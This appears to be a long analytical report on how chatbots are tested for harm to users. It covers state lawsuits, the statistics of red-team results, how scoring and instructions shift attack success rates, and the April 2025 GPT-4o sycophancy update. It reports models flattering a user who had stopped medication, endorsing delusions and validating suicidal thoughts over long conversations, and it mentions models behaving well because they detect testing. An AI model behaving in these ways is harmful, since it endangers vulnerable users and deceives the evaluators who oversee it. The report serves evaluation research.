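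The complaints are accusations, not court findings. OpenAI itself announced the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack is not in doubt, but it is unclear whether the company misled anyone about its testing. The Associated Press notes that everything the eight states describe may date from before August, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. Past conduct can still lead to penalties, but an order to change the product should depend on how it works now. The states reply that the current version may be no less dangerous, and the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests give some support for this.

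Some of the allegations are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account. Texas claims that free ChatGPT has no "gatekeeping or age verification mechanism whatsoever", wording that Florida had used in June. But OpenAI's software estimates users' ages, which is a form of gatekeeping, though not verification. Politics may also have influenced the timing or the targets, though that would not make the allegations false. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, points out that Elon Musk, a competitor of OpenAI, was backing the Texas attorney general's campaign for the US Senate.

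Suits like these can change products. In August 2026 Meta agreed to stronger child safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. It is too early to know whether fewer teenagers will be hurt as a result.

### Can legal duties do without tests?

Developers can fairly reply that a company can't show it has obeyed a legal duty without testing its product. An age limit works only as well as the age check, and someone has to find out how often the check fails. The evaluator that Texas wants would have to test each model before approving it.

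The sceptics' own evidence supports the reply, because it comes from testing. The Florida Attorney General argues that ChatGPT is unsafe for teenagers by citing tests in which outsiders posed as teenagers. In one set, by a Boston University psychiatrist, chatbots gave their support 90% of the time when a depressed teenager wanted to stay in her room for a month. The tests covered several chatbots, and Florida doesn't give a separate figure for ChatGPT. A court would have to ask the same questions about scripts, scoring and sample size as an auditor would.

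The amount of testing needed to enforce a legal duty varies greatly with the duty. If a law required a chatbot's memory to be off by default for children, an inspector could open an account and check within a minute. A law against encouraging self-harm would take thousands of conversations to check, and the result would still be uncertain. Sceptics of testing should therefore prefer rules about features and settings to rules about what a chatbot says.

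By contrast, the Texas proposal requires an evaluator to approve the safeguards but sets no pass mark, according to Bot Mutiny. Without one, approval could become the seal that Friedler and colleagues warn against, and two competent evaluators could reach opposite decisions about the same model.

The reply also shows only that tests are necessary, not that they are enough or that the company should choose the standard. Under voluntary testing, people hurt by a fault that nobody found bear the losses themselves. Under strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, the company must compensate them even if its tests were thorough and found no faults. If the company is instead liable only when it failed to take reasonable care, good testing becomes part of its defence, which gives it a reason to test well.

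Liability could also make companies less honest in their testing. A record of a fault that the company decided not to fix would help the other side in court, so managers might avoid looking for faults or recording them. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning that people may share less about a system's vulnerabilities if they treat red teaming as an audit. A law could reduce this risk by requiring certain tests and penalising companies that skip them.

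### The facts in dispute

Part of this disagreement is about values, such as how much risk adults should be free to take with a chatbot. The rest turns on five questions that evidence could help to answer:

- What does a clean result prove? A developer who has run 10,000 prompts without seeing harm may feel ready to launch. Sceptics answer that the result covers only those prompts.
- Do tests reach the harms of real use? The man who talks to his companion app every night is the hard case, because nothing goes wrong in any single conversation.
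- Do companies act on what they find? If they reliably repaired serious faults, there would be less need for courts to force them.
- Does usage analysis keep conversations private? If it doesn't, a company that studies its users in order to protect them exposes them to a new harm.
- Does usage analysis prevent serious harm? A company may learn that thousands of conversations mention suicide without being able to help any of the people who wrote them.

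## What a clean test result proves

A developer who has seen no harmful replies in 10,000 test prompts can work out how often the product might still be failing.

### The rule of three

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful reply to a proportion p of prompts, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one says nothing about the result of the next. The chance of n clean replies in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

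(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were above the limit, more than 95% of such tests would produce at least one failure.

Medical researchers use the rule when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 discussion by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who warned that seeing no cases doesn't mean there is no risk.

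AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests that researchers often use, has 520 prompts. If a chatbot refuses them all, the rule gives an upper limit of 3 ÷ 520, or about 0.58%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact figure as 0.57%, or 1 in 174. At that rate, a chatbot that has a million conversations a day would produce about 5,700 harmful ones, but the test result is also consistent with it producing none. The developer with 10,000 clean prompts can lower the limit to 300 a day, and lowering it to one a day would take three million clean prompts.

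This multiplication assumes that the testers drew their prompts at random from the million conversations, which red teams almost never do. If only 1,000 of the day's conversations resemble the test prompts, the limit for those is about six harmful conversations a day, and the test sets no limit for the other 999,000. Testers usually assume that ordinary conversations are safer than the ones they write. That is often reasonable, but ordinary requests can also produce harm, as when the teacher asked for a classroom story and got one in which Maria struggles. A red team would not call that request an attack.

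Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 questions from real users. On two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as close to one another as to the real questions. But those questions came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks might still resemble what attackers write.

### Weighing a clean result against a single failure

Someone deciding whether to release a product usually has an opinion about its safety before the test starts. Kaur calculates how much a clean result should change that opinion.

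Suppose there are two possibilities. Either the product gives harmful replies to 0.1% of prompts, which the company considers unsafe, or it does so for 0.05%, which the company can accept. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result if the product is unsafe, divided by the chance of a clean result if it is acceptable. With u for the unsafe rate and s for the acceptable one:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − u) ÷ (1 − s)]ⁿ

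(0.999 ÷ 0.9995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77

A ratio of 1 would be no evidence, and 0.77 is close to 1. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should still put the chance that the product is unsafe at 44%. The same 520 prompts are much more informative about common failures. If the two possible failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, and the estimated chance that the product is unsafe should fall from 50% to about 7%.

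Rearranging the formula gives the number of clean prompts needed to reach a target ratio t:

n ≥ ln t ÷ ln[(1 − u) ÷ (1 − s)]

In the last column of the table, the target is 0.1 and the acceptable rate is half the unsafe rate. A target of 0.1 means that the odds that the product is unsafe fall to a tenth of what they were.

| Unsafe rate | Chance that 520 prompts all come back clean | Clean prompts needed to put the 95% limit at this rate | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
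|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

The right target depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds, and thinks that releasing an unsafe product is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, needs a ratio of 0.01. That takes 915 clean prompts at a rate of 1 in 100, but 92,097 at 1 in 10,000. A small test is still not enough if the definition of "acceptable" changes. Even if the alternative to a 1-in-1,000 product is a perfect one, cutting the odds tenfold takes 2,302 clean prompts.

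Now suppose that one of the 520 replies is harmful. With the rates at 0.1% and 0.05%, the likelihood ratio is 1.54, and the 50% suspicion should rise to 61%. The single failure therefore shifts opinion more than a clean result would have. The two carry equal weight when the unsafe rate is:

ln 2 ÷ 520 ≈ 0.133%

Kaur concludes that one failure is stronger evidence than a clean result for harms rarer than about 1 in 750, and that the reverse is true for more common harms. The arithmetic is correct, but the claim about more common harms is easy to misread. If the possible failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result and a single failure in 520 tests both favour the lower rate, because a product with the higher rate should have failed about five times. The company would still have to repair the fault behind a single failure.

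### When 520 prompts are worth 150

All these figures assume independent trials, but the prompts in real test sets are not independent. Test developers often write many variations on a few templates, so a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the rest. The correction used for the simulated teenagers' repeated scripts applies here too. If the 520 prompts come in families of 25 and the correlation within a family is 0.1, they carry about as much information as 153 independent prompts, and the upper limit rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

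A careless choice of what to count can hide how often a model gives harmful replies. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 safety document for Claude 2, which reported harmful results on four of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five replies to each prompt, but the document left out how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful. That number mattered to users because they receive replies.

The dependence between replies is extreme when a model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested. All 520 clean replies then have the same cause, and another 5,000 prompts in the same style would add very little evidence.

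Mistakes in scoring also raise the limit. If the judge catches only half of the harmful replies, the true limit is twice what the rule of three gives. If it misses 87% of them, as the hate-speech tool did with its cases, 520 replies scored as clean would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 4.4%.

### What a good adaptive tester adds

Kaur's formula also applies to testers who adapt, if it uses the probability that a whole campaign of attacks finds harm instead of the probability that a single prompt fails. Suppose a red team finds serious harm in 90% of the unsafe products it attacks and in 10% of the acceptable ones. If one campaign finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 0.11, and a 50% suspicion that the product is unsafe falls to 10%. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to lower the suspicion that far, if unsafe products failed on 0.1% of prompts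 and acceptable ones on 0.05%.

A team with a high success rate may still break acceptable products almost as often as unsafe ones, which makes its clean results weak evidence of safety. If a team breaks 90% of unsafe products and 85% of acceptable ones, five campaigns in which it finds nothing could provide less evidence than one such campaign by the first team. If it broke both kinds equally often, its failure to break a product would provide no evidence. When a company publishes only an attack success rate, readers can't tell how well its team distinguishes unsafe products from acceptable ones.

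These percentages are illustrations, and measuring the real ones takes work. A company could make a copy of its chatbot with a known fault, such as a tendency to give dieting tips to children, and ask ten teams to look for problems without telling them about the fault. If nine found it, the best estimate of their success rate would be 90%, though the 95% range would run from about 55% to nearly 100%. Kaur notes that laboratories often build faulty models for comparison but almost never report how often their testers catch them. Measuring the other rate is harder still, because it requires a product that everyone agrees is safe enough.

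Adaptive testing also produces fewer trials than it seems to. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again, preferably with a different expert.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) points out that a one-in-a-million failure can still occur thousands of times a day at the scale of today's services. *SCARCE* (2026) reports that direct testing takes about 10 million runs to estimate a 1-in-100,000 failure rate to within about 10%, while a method that concentrates on the runs closest to failing takes only about 100,000.

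In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of samples needed by altering the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful replies more often, then correcting for the change. If the altered model was 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to measure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. An auditor with an ordinary account couldn't use this method, because it requires access to the model's internals.

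Researchers can also use a small test to forecast rare harmful replies. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, measured how likely each test prompt was to produce a harmful reply, even when the chance was tiny. They then tracked how the highest of these chances rose as they added prompts, and extended the trend. In their tests on dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on only 900 came within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. That is impressive for a forecast, but with that margin of error, a forecast of ten injuries could mean anything from one to 100.

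These results weaken Kaur's conclusion that tests of feasible size can't certify the rarest harms. That conclusion assumed direct sampling and at most 100,000 independent trials, and Kaur had said that better methods of eliciting rare failures were most likely to change what tests can certify. But *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that some earlier work checked its methods only against direct sampling, which leaves its estimates for the rarest events unverified.

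The methods also provide little evidence of how often real users will meet a failure. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, can prove a minimum chance that a model will give a harmful reply, but only for one fixed prompt. That chance also depends on the product's settings. In their example, a model gave no harmful replies to a prompt at one level of randomness and four at a higher level. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, cover a range of prompts, but a computer generates them, and the researchers say the results do not estimate how common a behaviour is in use. They tested for excessively long and repetitive replies, which waste money but rarely injure anyone.

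### Two tests, two winners

If a clean result is hard to interpret, a company might prefer to show that its product fails less often than a competitor's. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such a comparison is valid only if the two attack success rates measure the same thing and do so accurately. Comparing rates that measure different things, they say, is like comparing the two-year survival rate for a new drug with the three-year survival rate for an old one.

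Two hypothetical products show how much the choice can matter. Product A always gives a harmful reply to ten of 100 requests and never to the other 90. Product B has a 4% chance of giving a harmful reply each time someone makes any of the 100 requests.

| Test | Product A | Product B | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make each request once | 10% | 4% | B |
| Make each request 50 times and count it if any reply is harmful | 10% | 87% | A |

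The 87% comes from 1 − 0.96⁵⁰. Neither test is wrong. Product B is safer for a frightened teenager who asks once, but Product A is safer against someone who will keep asking until a request works. A's fault is also easier to repair, because the same ten requests trigger it every time.

The ranking of real models can also change with the number of replies tested. Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. With one reply per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both failed on 1.6% of requests. After 10,000 replies per request, Llama had failed at least once on 74% and Qwen on 64%. Some of those failures may be the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless replies would record at least one false failure on 63% of requests, even if every reply were harmless.

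Changing only the method of scoring replies can also reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a published attack on two of Anthropic's models. When a set of fixed rules scored the replies, the attack succeeded 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT scored them, it succeeded 64% of the time against Haiku and 36% against Sonnet. A customer choosing the safer model would have picked Haiku based on the fixed rules and Sonnet based on ChatGPT's scores.

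Repeated attempts can also make an attack look more effective than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues took the set of 160 prompts that included the dating-app question and sent each one to a Llama 2 model 50 times, with the randomness turned up and no special technique. At least one reply counted as harmful for 83% of the prompts. In an earlier study, the best of 17 specialised attacks had scored 88% on that model, and many had scored below 60%. The comparison is approximate because the judges in the two studies were not identical, but much of those attacks' apparent success may have come from asking 50 times.

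Comparing one product's scores across different harms is also unreliable. A lower success rate for violence than for sexual content may only mean that the testers wrote easier questions about sex.

### How the instructions change the result

Even with the same product, judge and way of counting, results depend on what the testers were told to do. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods (38 manual, 190 automated) in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. Instructions ranged from a single line asking testers to make the AI behave badly to several hundred words of rules and strategies. Some did not define harm.

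The researchers then ran a simulation. They had a language model rewrite the instructions from five real exercises for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to a person's autonomy) at three levels of detail. The most general instruction might mention only physical harm, the middle one loss of life, and the most specific one how to make the poison ricin. This gave 45 sets of instructions. For each set, a single attacking model wrote 100 prompts and refined them against each of five target models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 produced usable results. Another model scored the replies.

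| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Level of detail about the harm | General 18.3%, middle 16.1%, specific 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The effect of a more detailed brief depended on the type of harm, which the averages do not show. Naming a specific psychological harm raised the success rate from 20.7% to 22.7%, while naming a specific physical harm lowered it from 14.6% to 12.5%. One likely reason is that developers guard heavily against well-known dangers such as ricin, so an attacker with a vaguer brief finds dangers that are less well guarded.

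Feffer and colleagues estimated that the odds of a successful attack typically varied by a factor of 1.31 with the target model and 1.24 with the kind of harm. The kind of harm therefore mattered almost as much as the target model. The main patterns held when the researchers used an unnamed leading commercial model as the attacker and, separately, as the target.

The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker than the large number of attempts suggests. Each of the five original documents either had examples or didn't, and the rewriting left that unchanged, so the comparison is between five documents that differ in many other ways. The results also may not apply to human testers, because the attackers were language models. People might get bored, misunderstand a long document or follow a hunch, and a definition that discourages a model from attacking might help a person.

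Dropping definitions on this evidence would be a mistake, because the people scoring the replies still need them. A company could give the definition to the scorers and the examples to the attackers. The evidence is more immediately useful for judging claims of progress. A company that tested last year's chatbot with examples and this year's without them could report that successful attacks fell by a third, from 21.7% to 14.4%, without having improved anything. These differences matter less for very rare harms, because a shift of that size is small compared with the error in an upper limit that may be hundreds of times too high.

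### Harms that testing can certify, and harms that are too rare

Testing can show that a product fails in fewer than about 1 in 100 of the conversations where a given failure could occur. Many consumer harms are common enough for this to be useful, including leaving out a crisis line when a user needs one, giving dieting tips to someone who says she is 13, agreeing to romantic role play with a child, and inventing a law. The Youth AI Safety Institute's 95% pass mark for severe harms allows up to one failure in 20, and 59 independent conversations without a failure would be enough to show that a product meets it.

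Most products will fail sometimes, and the range of plausible failure rates then matters more than the single measured rate. *PresenceBench* (2026), which tests how well models adapt to a user's state of mind, reports that human reviewers found 13 safety failures in 360 cases, a rate of 3.6% with a 95% range of 1.9% to 6.1%. For one group of models, they found 3 failures in 90 cases, with a range of 0.7% to 9.4%. This smaller sample showed that failures happened but left too wide a range to tell whether they were rare.

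A company or a well-funded auditor could establish a limit of 1 in 1,000 for each harm with about 3,000 clean conversations. A limit of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 with direct testing, and few test sets contain that many different situations. Newer estimation methods may help the developer, but they can't yet be used to certify a product for its users.

Some harms are rare only because the situation that triggers them is rare, and testers can check for these by creating that situation themselves. Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations mentions suicide, and the chatbot gives a dangerous reply in 1% of those. Only 1 in 100,000 of all conversations would then include such a reply, but testers who write suicidal conversations could rule out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence after 299 tests without a dangerous reply, provided the tests resemble real conversations. They can't do this for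 a harm whose trigger nobody has identified, such as a delusion that grows out of an apparently harmless hobby.

Clean tests also can't prove a chatbot safe when a single failure may be fatal. In this example, 1,000 of the chatbot's million daily conversations are with suicidal users. After 299 clean tests, it could still be giving a dangerous reply in ten of those conversations every day. Lowering that limit to one a day would take 3,000 clean tests, and one a year would take about 1.1 million. A company can therefore certify that its chatbot nearly always responds properly to a suicidal user, but it can't use the same tests to promise that the chatbot will never encourage a suicide.

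## Do tests before release catch harms that build up in use?

Testers can send a chatbot the same suicidal message 299 times, but some harms are not triggered by any single message. Suppose a man who has hardly slept for a week tells a chatbot he has found a secret pattern in the prime numbers. The chatbot calls the idea intriguing and offers to help him develop it, which would be a good reply to a maths student. He comes back every night, and the chatbot remembers the project and praises each new page. After a month, he leaves his job to warn the government about his discovery.

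As with the companion character that always expressed regret when its user left, no single reply broke a rule. The harm depended on the man's state of mind, which his first message didn't reveal, and on a chatbot that remembered the earlier nights' conversations and encouraged him for a month. A tester who opens a new account and sends three messages doesn't reproduce any of these conditions.

Worsening suicidal thoughts can be just as hard to see. Asking how to find a new home for a cat can be a warning sign if the person explained the evening before why they no longer want to live. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) acknowledges that warning signs can be spread over separate conversations, so that the later one looks harmless by itself. Few testers look across conversations, and most of the practitioners Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed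 tested only single exchanges.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of this kind is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

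OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write replies, rating the replies with several reward signals, and making highly rated replies more likely. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, so their thumbs-up ratings probably made the model even more sycophantic.

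OpenAI then put the new model through its usual checks.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test sets | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt to use, with no explicit instruction to look for sycophancy | Some testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly malicious requests, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI mentions nothing that counted against release |
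| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the model |

OpenAI red-teams its frontier models and risky new features, but its account mentions no red teaming of this update. The company also had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The trial with users was a poor substitute because OpenAI had trained the model partly on the same kind of approval that the trial measured, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in it.

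OpenAI released the new version because its test results were good, despite a few experts' unease. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

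Users had posted alarming replies from ChatGPT in the meantime. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) repeats a report from one user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

OpenAI repaired the harm quickly, but two earlier steps failed. First, nobody had built a test for sycophancy, so the company was hardly looking for it. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, sjadler (2025), who led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, emphasizes this gap. Second, the experts still noticed a problem, but OpenAI released the model anyway because it judged that their doubts weren't serious enough to delay the launch. A dedicated test would have helped mainly by giving the experts a number to support their doubts.

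OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems of personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch. It said it would block a launch based on testers' impressions of these problems, even when trials with users looked good. It also planned an early-testing phase for volunteers. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

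### How safeguards weaken in long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) says that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports that Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI that month, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son over a period of months.

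*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with real chats. The researchers drew on 391,562 messages from the chats of people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Most of the chatbot's messages came from GPT-4o. The researchers selected 589 stretches of conversation, each up to 20 messages long, from 18 people. After each message the person had written, they gave a newer model the conversation up to that point and collected its reply. They then returned to the original transcript for the next message, so the newer model was always continuing a conversation that another chatbot had steered. A judging model checked the replies for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming a unique bond with the user.

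The researchers also gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 more of the conversation history. With 350 earlier messages added, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm, in conversations where the person had expressed suicidal thoughts, rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Across broader categories, each extra 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and romantic or friendly attachment by about 6. The model didn't become measurably more flattering or more likely to help someone cause harm. Length still had an effect after the researchers accounted for how often the chatbot had behaved badly earlier in the conversation, so GPT-5.4 was not merely copying that behaviour.

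Most of the failures appeared without the extra history, so testers can expose much of the problem by replaying 20 messages from a conversation that went wrong. The table shows some results from these shorter tests. Each percentage is a share of replies in conversations that the researchers chose because the original chatbot showed the behaviour.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Showed romantic interest | Discouraged self-harm |
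|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 10.7% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 71.9% | 37.4% |

Developers have since replaced most of these models, but the differences between them show that a chatbot's tendency to feed a delusion varies greatly with how its maker trained it. Newer and larger models were not reliably safer. GPT-4o did worse on delusions than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Claude Opus 4.7 showed more attachment to users than the smaller Haiku.

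The self-harm figures are uncertain because they come from only six people's conversations, and the judging model agreed with human reviewers about 78% of the time. A reply that failed to discourage self-harm was not necessarily dangerous, since the previous reply may have discouraged it. GPT-5.4 never helped anyone to harm themselves in the shorter tests. But the tests may understate the risk, because the researchers ran the models without the memory that products such as ChatGPT now have. When they ran GPT-4o again, it endorsed delusions in 36.7% of its replies, compared with 85.4% in the original transcripts. Some drop was inevitable because they had picked the worst stretches, but they also suspect that memory and hidden instructions had made the real product worse than the model alone.

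Other researchers use simulated users, who can react to what the chatbot writes. *TherapyProbe* (2026) had software play six characters in conversation with three chatbots, searching for the turns most likely to lead to trouble, and reports 67 different routes to failure. All three chatbots had passed tests in which someone says plainly that they are suicidal, but they failed when the character revealed it indirectly over several messages. The most common failure was a spiral in which the chatbot kept reflecting the character's feelings back without offering another way to see them.

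*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes how newer models responded to a simulated teenage girl. Claude Sonnet 5 recognised the risk in her first message. By the tenth exchange of the same scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro was treating her wish to escape as a desire for peace and suggesting distractions, without mentioning a crisis service. By the twentieth, Grok 4.3 had given her crisis lines but had also validated her suicidal thoughts. Grok would have passed a test that only checked for a hotline number. These are single conversations, so they can't show how often each model fails.

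### What is known about cause

A chatbot can write something harmful without harming the person who reads it. To find out whether chatbots make people lonelier or more dependent, researchers have to follow people over time, preferably after randomly assigning them to different kinds of use.

The largest such experiment here is the four-week study that the Florida Attorney General cites against OpenAI, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025). The researchers, some of them at OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal subjects, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. People assigned personal subjects became slightly lonelier than those with a free choice, but tended to depend less on the chatbot. Voice seemed to protect people from loneliness and dependence at first, but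 this advantage faded among heavy users.

Participants were randomly assigned to different versions, so the study is good evidence that voice and subject matter have some effect. Its best-known result, the link between heavy use and loneliness and dependence, is weaker because people chose how much to use the chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes the associations as small and adds that the experiment had no group of non-users, so changes over the four weeks might have happened without ChatGPT.

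Smaller studies help to explain why people become attached to chatbots, but they don't settle how that attachment affects them. The same paper reviews one in which researchers encouraged 89 people to talk to a chatbot socially for at least ten minutes a day. Participants attributed their attachment partly to the chatbot's non-judgmental and understanding manner.

Some evidence on sycophancy is more direct. Moore and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in *Science* by Cheng, Lee and others, which concludes that sycophantic AI promotes dependence and weakens people's intentions to act considerately towards others. If so, a release test for sycophancy measures something that matters to users' welfare, although the intentions people report to researchers may not last.

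The evidence that chatbots cause delusions is much weaker. The 18 people in *DelusionEval* took part because they had been harmed, and the researchers had no comparison group of equally heavy users who stayed well. A person who is becoming psychotic may also start writing to a chatbot all night, so the illness may cause long conversations as well as result from them. Researchers can't ethically test this by assigning vulnerable people to a chatbot that encourages delusions. However, the replayed conversations show that chatbots differ greatly in how they respond to the same person, so a company can reduce its chatbot's contribution without knowing how the illness began.

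### The reply that known harms can be tested for

Developers can argue, with good reason, that even if they missed these harms at first, they can test for them once they know what to look for. They can simulate long conversations, ask clinicians what a good reply would be, and compare each new model's replies with that standard.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it had no release tests for emotional reliance or for signs of psychosis and mania. It built both that autumn and ran them on the August 15 version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that only 27.3% of that version's replies met the company's rules on mental health, and 50.7% met those on emotional reliance. An October 3 update scored 92.6% and 97.6%. The tests used hard cases, as OpenAI's other tests do, so the August version did much better in ordinary use. But OpenAI had released it with a serious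 fault that no release test covered, more than three months after promising to learn from the sycophancy episode.

More than 170 clinicians worked on the October update by writing ideal replies, advising on policy and rating answers. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed over 1,800 replies to difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones than with GPT-4o. That is a large improvement, but it leaves 48% to 61% as many undesirable replies as before. The experts agreed 71% to 77% of the time. If they rated half the replies as undesirable, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, would be only 0.42 to 0.54.

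A clearer scoring guide can help scorers agree. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites VERA-MH, a public test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. On that test, licensed clinicians reached a reliability score of 0.77 with one another, and an AI judge reached 0.81 against their consensus. Scorers can also rate a whole pattern instead of one reply. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) gives a chatbot the worst mark on one ten-point scale if it repeatedly reinforces a person's avoidance or need for reassurance. That scale could flag the chatbot that praised the sleepless man's prime numbers every night.

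People can still disagree with standards that experts set. OpenAI published an example of a good reply to a user who preferred talking to AI over people. The reply recommended human company, then asked what made talking to ChatGPT feel easier or better. A journalist at Platformer objected that the question invites a compliment and prolongs the conversation, even though the reply was meant to reduce the user's dependence.

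Simulating the person is harder than scoring the replies. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) runs 30 invented characters through three courses of distress, each with and without a delusional belief, to separate the effect of the delusion from that of the distress. Human reviewers could usually tell how distressed a character was meant to be, with an agreement score of 0.81, but were less able to recognise the delusions, with a score of 0.57. Replaying transcripts avoids this problem of realism, but the person in a transcript can't react to a better answer. A company could afford to use both methods. All 45 runs of *DelusionEval* cost about $3,500 in computing, by its researchers' estimate.

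Outsiders have more trouble obtaining the conversations. Moore and colleagues did not release the longer histories because they could not reliably remove identifying details, so other researchers can't repeat the 350-message test.

### What the newest models score

OpenAI now tests each new model in long conversations with a simulated user that adapts to the model's replies. The figures below, from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), are the shares of the model's messages that followed the company's rules.

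| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 81.8% | 97.6% | 84.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 100% | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 100% | 99.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.9% | 96.3% | 91.3% |

Counting messages makes the results look better than they might feel to a user. Suppose each conversation contains 20 replies and the failures are independent. The chance that GPT-5.5 Instant gets through a self-harm conversation without breaking a rule is then:

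0.913²⁰ ≈ 0.16

On that assumption, 84% of the conversations would include at least one bad reply. If the bad replies were all in the same few conversations, the figure could be as low as 9%. Readers would need a score for whole conversations to tell which figure is closer to the truth, and neither describes ordinary use.

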